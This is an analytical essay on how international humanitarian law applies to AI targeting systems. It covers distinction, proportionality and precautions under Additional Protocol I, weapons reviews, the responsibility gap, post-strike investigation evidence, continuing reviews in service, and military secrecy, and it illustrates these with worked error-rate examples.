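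The agreement came early on 21 November. A group of experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, possibly that of a binding protocol, Anews reports. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the agreement a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not given a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

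The experts can return to understanding and traceability, but they decide by consensus, so any opponent of the September wording can block it again. Delegates who want traceability back may do better to propose Utrecht's sentence on logs than the disputed word, because it is easier to establish whether a state has records of an attack than to agree on what "traceable" means.

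## Legal duties before an attack and accountability after it

Weapons that use AI already fall under the law of armed conflict, regardless of what the experts in Geneva agree on. This law has no rule about neural networks, but Kwik and Van Engers (2021) argue in *Algorithmic fog of war* that an armed force could still break it by using a fully opaque weapon, because many of its rules depend on someone foreseeing what the weapon will do.

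The main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, whose 175 parties include Britain, Australia and China. According to Wikiwand's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, the United States, Iran and Pakistan had signed but not ratified it by June 2025, and Israel, India and Turkey had not signed. Those six states must still obey the parts of it that have become customary law, which binds every state, including the basic rules on what a force may attack. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law also requires a formal review of new weapons, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

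### What an attacker has to know

Under the rule of distinction, a force may attack fighters and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. A missile launcher qualifies by its nature. A truck usually doesn't, but one carrying rockets to the front qualifies by its use. Even a recogniser that never confused trucks with launchers would therefore not be enough to determine whether a particular truck is a military objective.

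People are harder to classify, because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) cites a US Navy handbook, which states that international law does not define direct participation. The handbook calls for an honest determination based on all the relevant facts. An officer who sees only a name and a score has few facts on which to base that determination.

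Article 50 of the protocol requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilians. Neither article sets the level of doubt at which its presumption applies. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. The Pentagon added a presumption of protection to its law of war manual in 2023.

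When deciding whether there is doubt about a target, an officer has to consider everything they know, not just the system's average accuracy. Suppose trials show that 96 of every 100 launcher labels are right, which gives odds of 24 to 1 that a label is correct. If lorries carrying pipes from a quarry make false labels eight times as common on one road, there will be 32 false labels for every 96 true ones, and the odds fall to 3 to 1. An officer who had heard about the quarry could hardly claim to have no doubt.

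The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The commander must therefore estimate who is nearby, what the explosion would do to them, and how much military advantage would come from destroying the target. Software may help a great deal with the first two estimates. Military advantage changes with the campaign, since a missile launcher that threatens tomorrow's river crossing matters more than one that has run out of missiles. The Lieber Institute quotes Germany's position that military advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract.

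Article 57 adds duties of precaution. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose weapons and methods that minimise incidental harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, so a person or a system in the weapon must be able to detect the mistake and stop the attack.

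Article 36 applies much earlier, when a state develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer therefore needs to know how the weapon performs across the conditions of its expected use, and can approve it with restrictions, such as a ban on using it in towns. Lawyers dispute whether decision-support software counts as a means or method of warfare, as Kwik notes in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2025). The truck recogniser might therefore need a legal review inside a missile but not on an analyst's workstation. Directive 3000.09 similarly seems to cover only the missile.

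### Whether opacity itself breaks the law

The case that it can do so goes roughly as follows:

1. Reviewers and commanders must form a reasonable expectation of how a weapon will behave.
2. Nobody can form one about a fully opaque system in conditions that differ from its tests.
3. Battlefields differ from tests, partly because the enemy works to make them differ.
4. So a force that uses such a system on a battlefield cannot fulfil its duties.

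To support the first step, Kwik and Van Engers cite legal writers who consider a weapon unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. They also cite the M-87 Orkan, a rocket fired at Zagreb during the Yugoslav wars. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal regarded it as indiscriminate because nobody could aim it at specific targets in the city. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross similarly called on governments to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

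The Lieber Institute post goes further and argues that commanders need to understand the basis of each recommendation. Its author, a professor at West Point, thinks it is difficult to verify a target without knowing what information the system used to identify it and how that information was weighed. He criticises a political declaration on military AI, adopted by the United States and other countries in November 2023, because it calls for transparent methods, data and documentation but not for explainable models.

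The opposing view is that a reasonable commander can rely on a weapon that has performed well in trials, and Kwik and Van Engers themselves provide much of the support for it. They accept that no weapon has ever been 100% accurate and that an isolated malfunction doesn't make a weapon unlawful. The law also doesn't penalise people who acted rationally and in good faith on a mistaken but reasonable expectation. In their view, the commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will work in the situation at hand, but demanding a technical trace when lives are at stake would be unrealistic. They report that knowing how inputs affect outputs would probably be enough.

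That concession brings the two sides close to agreement. Knowing how inputs affect outputs is predictability, which good trials and training can supply even for a system nobody can explain. The second step of the argument therefore holds only outside the tested conditions. A force that sends a recogniser tested on desert roads into a wet forest probably breaks the law, but the same would be true if it used a readable rule list that nobody had tried in a forest. Opacity makes it harder to tell where the tested conditions end. Anyone reading the rule list can see that it depends on the length of the load, but a network's users may learn of a similar weakness only from its mistakes.

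The Lieber Institute post is more convincing about proportionality than about distinction. For distinction, a commander can use a second photograph to check that a target is a launcher, without knowing how the software recognised it. But if software weighs civilian harm against military advantage and returns only "proportionate", nobody can observe the right answer independently, so trials cannot measure an error rate in the usual way. The commander would need to see the estimated harm and the assumed advantage separately and weigh them personally.

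In *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Salmanowitz (2018) expected that if DARPA's research succeeded, legal debate would move from whether an operator can predict what a weapon will do to whether the weapon's decisions are accurate enough. She also suggested that a weapon could engage a target only if its own explanation met certain criteria. In a system built on explicit rules, this check would be one more rule, but in a neural network with post-hoc explanations, it would be only as reliable as those explanations were faithful to the network.

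Tested reliability also does not settle how much error the law should tolerate. No quantitative standard exists yet, and Kwik and Van Engers urge governments to consider one. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the standard of civilian protection could gradually weaken if forces substitute probabilities for the qualitative judgements the law requires. It recommends that states explain in their doctrine how they will maintain that standard.

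### A model that is right 96% of the time

Suppose a force can choose between two recognisers, both tested on desert roads in dry weather. One is a neural network that nobody can explain, and 96 of every 100 vehicles it labels as launchers are launchers. The other is a short list of rules based on load length and axles, and it is right about 90 of every 100 vehicles it labels as launchers. The two find about the same number of launchers.

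If the force attacks every vehicle labelled as a launcher, it destroys 4 trucks per 100 attacks using the network and 10 using the rule list. In these conditions, the law seems to favour the network, because Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and the better recogniser is available. A commander who chose the rule list because its mistakes are easier to explain would have to justify destroying 6 more trucks per 100 attacks.

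The comparison changes if analysts check the labels. An analyst who knows that the rule list relies on the load can look for pipes. Let c be the share of the rule list's errors that analysts catch, and suppose they catch none of the network's. The rule list then causes fewer wrongful attacks if:

10 × (1 − c) < 4

This requires c to be above 60%. If analysts also caught one of the network's four errors, c would have to exceed 70%. Rates this high are possible with good photographs and enough time, but Bansal's experiments with explained advice give no reason to assume them.

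Unfamiliar conditions matter too. Suppose the network is right only 60% of the time outside the conditions of its trials, and let q be the share of its labels that come from there. Its errors per 100 labels are then:

4 × (1 − q) + 40 × q = 4 + 36 × q

This reaches 10 when q is one sixth. Suppose also that the rule list stays at 10 errors, because engineers can read from its rules where it will fail and the force does not use it there. The rule list is then safer once more than about 17% of labels come from unfamiliar conditions. So the commander has to know how closely today's conditions match the trials, and a figure of 96% does not measure this.

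The force could also use both the network and the rule list, and attack only when both label a vehicle a launcher. If the rule list repeats one in five of the network's errors and confirms 90% of the real launchers, then for every 100 vehicles the network labels as launchers, the force would attack an average of 86.4 launchers and 0.8 trucks. Fewer than 1% of the attacks would hit trucks, but the force would pass over about ten launchers. The gain would shrink if both systems made the same mistake about long loads.

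A weapons reviewer could reasonably approve the network for dry desert roads and require a new review before anyone uses it elsewhere. The law does not generally favour the explainable model, but it requires a force using the opaque one to know enough to keep it within its limits.

### Who answers for a mistaken strike

Suppose an officer approves a strike on the truck 40 seconds after the recogniser labels it a launcher with a score of 0.9. The strike kills the driver and a passenger, and a patrol later finds that the truck was carrying pipes. Four kinds of responsibility could follow, and each depends on different facts.

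Under Article 91 of the protocol, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. The families would have to show that the strike violated the law, without having to identify a guilty individual. This is difficult if the officer's mistake was reasonable. A government can still choose to pay without admitting a violation.

Command responsibility, set out in Articles 86 and 87, requires commanders to prevent and repress breaches by their subordinates. A superior is responsible if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not do what was feasible to stop it. A colonel who read reports that officers were approving labels without looking at the images would risk being held responsible.

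An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, applies these two provisions to a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by a coalition partner's model. The provisions fit this case imperfectly, because a commander is directly responsible for authorising a strike and software is not a subordinate. They are more relevant to the commander's superiors, who decided that 90 seconds was enough.

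Individual criminal liability requires a guilty state of mind. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but the officer believed the truck was a launcher. Kwik and Van Engers note that the International Criminal Court generally requires a defendant to have known that the result would occur in the ordinary course of events. They compare the case of Coscia, a trader whom an American court convicted over an algorithm that manipulated markets with false orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for that function. Prosecuting him would have been much harder if Coscia had asked only for profit and the algorithm had developed the tactic without being instructed to.

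Some courts have accepted a lower standard, which requires only that the defendant was aware of a risk and went ahead. Kwik and Van Engers think even this standard would not be met if the system were completely opaque to the user, so opacity would protect the people who chose it from liability. That seems too generous to the user, because someone who fires a weapon knowing they can't tell what it will hit is aware of a serious risk. Opacity would be a stronger defence for an officer whose superiors had vouched for the system.

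Moral responsibility extends beyond legal responsibility. An officer who broke no law might still owe the victims' families an honest account of the attack, and a contractor who misleadingly described a system as "extensively tested" in a brochure might deserve blame even if no court could hold the contractor liable.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that learning machines can leave nobody responsible at all. Andreas Matthias named this the responsibility gap in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007 in *Killer Robots*. Together, their arguments run:

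1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
2. Nobody can fully foresee or control a machine that learns its own behaviour.
3. So such a machine can cause harm for which no person is responsible.
4. War is just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
5. So a force should not let such machines decide whom to kill.

Sparrow argued against holding the programmers responsible, because they may have warned that the weapon could choose wrongly, and against holding the commander responsible, who cannot control its choices once it is active. He also rejected holding the machine responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. At least his conclusion about the machine is consistent with the law, which "imposes obligations on persons", and not on weapons, according to the Pentagon's law of war manual as quoted by Salmanowitz.

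The usual reply is that responsibility lies with those who field the system. This reply challenges the first premise, which demands too much if it requires foreseeing each event. A person who throws bricks off a roof is responsible for hitting a pedestrian even if they could not foresee which one. Likewise, a commander who knows that 4 of every 100 labels are wrong can foresee that 100 unchecked attacks will destroy about four trucks. Salmanowitz adds that explanations could strengthen this reply, because operators would review a system's reasons in simulations before delegating tasks to it, and investigators could trace a failure to whoever decided to delegate.

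Foreseeing an average does not prove fault, though. If the commander took every feasible precaution and the attack was otherwise lawful, the fourth truck may be a tragedy for which nobody deserves blame. This already happens in conventional warfare. If a gust of wind carries a missile aimed at a radio station into the apartments next door, the person who launched it caused the deaths but may have acted properly. If every blameless death were a responsibility gap, there would be such gaps throughout conventional warfare.

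The second premise is strongest for a fault that nobody had reason to expect, in conditions where the system had performed well. It is weak if the developers skipped tests or a commander used the system outside its approved conditions, because then an identifiable person made an avoidable mistake. Many alleged gaps would probably turn out to involve such mistakes if investigators had the records. Responsibility is often hard to assign because dozens of people each contributed a little and each can blame someone else.

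Another reply is that a general could sign a statement, before a unit uses the recogniser, accepting responsibility for any mistaken strike. The statement could commit the general to duties such as answering questions, paying compensation from the general's budget, and resigning after serious failures. It might also encourage the general to demand better tests. It would not justify prison for a fault the general could not have discovered, because a signature does not create a guilty mind. Kwik and Van Engers report that several writers reject strict liability, meaning liability without fault, in a military context for legal, philosophical and economic reasons. Holding the general to the statement would also be unfair if the general had no power to withdraw the system.

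The fourth premise is plausible if "answer for" means that someone must investigate, explain, compensate and correct, but much harder to accept if it means that someone must be guilty of every wrongful death. On the first reading, a state could meet the requirement even after a blameless error, as long as it kept the evidence and acted on it. The argument then supports requiring records and working investigations for these weapons, and prohibiting any such weapon for which a force cannot provide both.

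### Investigating the strike on the truck

An investigator who arrives after the strike would want several kinds of evidence. The details in the table are invented.

| Evidence | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event log | The recogniser gave this image 0.9 at 18:42, and the officer approved the strike 40 seconds later | Why the score was high and what the officer considered |
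| Archived model version | The same image scores 0.9 again, so this is probably the model that the unit used | Whether anyone should have fielded it |
| Training records | Only 11 training images showed trucks with long loads | Whether this shortage caused the error |
| Test records | Testers had seen the model mislabel 6 of 40 trucks with long loads | Whether the warning reached the officer |
| Post-hoc explanation, with a further run | The load mattered: with it covered, the score falls to 0.4 | What would happen with other trucks, and what anyone knew |
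| Screen recording, briefings and messages | The officer saw the label and score, and nobody had sent the unit a warning about loads | What the officer was thinking |

The explanation is useful early in the investigation because it gives the investigator a reason to search the test records for long loads, where they find the 6 errors in 40. But the result depends on what replaces the covered load, so an army could choose the version that best suited its account unless someone outside the chain of command repeated the work with several replacements.

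The test records matter more than the heat map for deciding who was at fault, because the heat map could be identical in all four of the following cases. If the testers reported the problem and the ministry never told the unit, the main failure was the ministry's. If the warning reached the officer, who approved the strike without checking the load, much of the blame shifts to the officer. If nobody had tested long loads, the investigator should ask the weapons reviewer why. If the recogniser had handled 3,000 such trucks without an error, the strike begins to look like an accident.

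The law also judges commanders on what they knew at the time. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general who laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly expected a Soviet pursuit. A tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because his belief was reasonable given the information he had. An explanation that an investigator computes after an attack cannot show what an officer knew before it. At most it can show that someone with the model, the tools and a reason to look could have discovered the fault.

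An explanation that the officer saw on the screen is a different kind of evidence, because it helps to show why the officer believed the label. A heat map centred on the load, for example, would do this even if later tests proved it unfaithful to the model. To understand why the model produced the label, investigators could get help from a faithful explanation computed afterwards, even though the officer never saw it. They need to keep these two questions apart, and they can reliably answer the one about the officer only with a log of exactly what appeared on the screen.

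Some of this evidence may not survive. Kwik and Van Engers note that investigations are especially difficult if the weapon destroys itself on impact. Such a weapon would have to transmit its log before it hits, which jamming could prevent. Kwik suggests that designers could make AI systems record all their inputs and outputs, like an airliner's flight recorder. The US Senate's clause on targeting data and logic could make some records compulsory, if Congress enacts it.

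### Reviews that continue in service

A legal review before adoption cannot find every fault, so Kwik proposes that forces keep reviewing AI systems while they use them. In one of his hypothetical cases, drones repeatedly kill civilians because a local clothing pattern, seen from a particular angle, triggers a misclassification. Several platoons encounter this error over a month, but each commander may regard a single mistake as an anomaly.

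A simple calculation shows why they might miss the pattern. Suppose ten platoons each use the drones 50 times, and this fault causes a wrongful attack in 1% of uses. The chance that a given platoon sees at least two cases is:

1 − 0.99^50 − 50 × 0.01 × 0.99^49 ≈ 9%

A headquarters that collects all 500 reports has about a 96% chance of seeing at least two such cases. It could also notice that the victims wore similar clothes. Kwik wants platoons to share reports with each other as well as with their superiors, so that they can react before a formal review finishes.

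Most rules for repeating a review apply when the system or its environment changes. In the drone case neither has changed, but people have now discovered a fault that was there from the start. Kwik argues that new knowledge should also reopen the legal assessment. The Cove proposes that Australia require a fresh review when a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model in a decision-support system. A sensible policy would include both triggers, since retraining can also introduce new faults.

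Until engineers find the cause, Kwik wants commanders to assume the broadest plausible explanation. If drones have killed several local civilians, a commander might withhold the drones wherever such civilians are present. It would be unreasonable to allow flights when nobody is wearing distinctive clothes, because the commander has not confirmed that the clothes are the cause. Likewise, after two mistaken strikes on lorries, a heat map highlighting their loads would not justify further attacks on vehicles with short loads until engineers had confirmed the cause.

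Kwik presents this as best practice, not existing law. He accepts that tracking civilian harm after every attack would take drones and analysts from other work. He also cites Hathaway and Khan's research on American practice, which found that the data that forces collect after attacks are often incomplete and mostly concern whether an attack achieved its military objective.

Forces also have an incentive to collect little information about civilian harm, because this protects their officers, at least from prosecution for the first few mistakes. Continuing to use a system after receiving reports of a pattern of mistakes would be unreasonable and could support a criminal case against a commander, but one who never received the reports has a good defence. A clear duty to collect and circulate them would remove much of this advantage, because failing to do so would itself be a breach of duty.

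### Secrecy

Even complete records are of little use to outsiders if the force classifies them. The Lieber Institute post distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate concealment from opacity caused by technical ignorance or the model's complexity. It describes a high level of secrecy about targeting systems as inevitable and appropriate. This position is reasonable because an enemy could exploit any weakness it learned of.

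But secrecy also hides mistakes. Kwik notes that few states are open about their weapons reviews, so outsiders can rarely tell how often states conduct them. On Lavender, The Cove argues that Israel's procedures were either inadequate, as the press reports suggest, or adequate but not documented well enough to withstand independent review. In a coalition, the commander who approves a strike may also have no right to inspect a partner's model, and the partner may refuse to release its test records to the commander's own investigators.

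The Cove proposes that each unit keep a review record for every strike that AI recommends, naming the model, its confidence score, the evidence used for verification and any concern about the training data. A force could give these records to investigators who have security clearance and do not answer to the commander involved. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each record on the day of the strike. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the target or the model, but it would no longer match the record if someone altered it later. The public would not have to take the force's word that the record was the original, but would still have to trust the investigators' conclusions.
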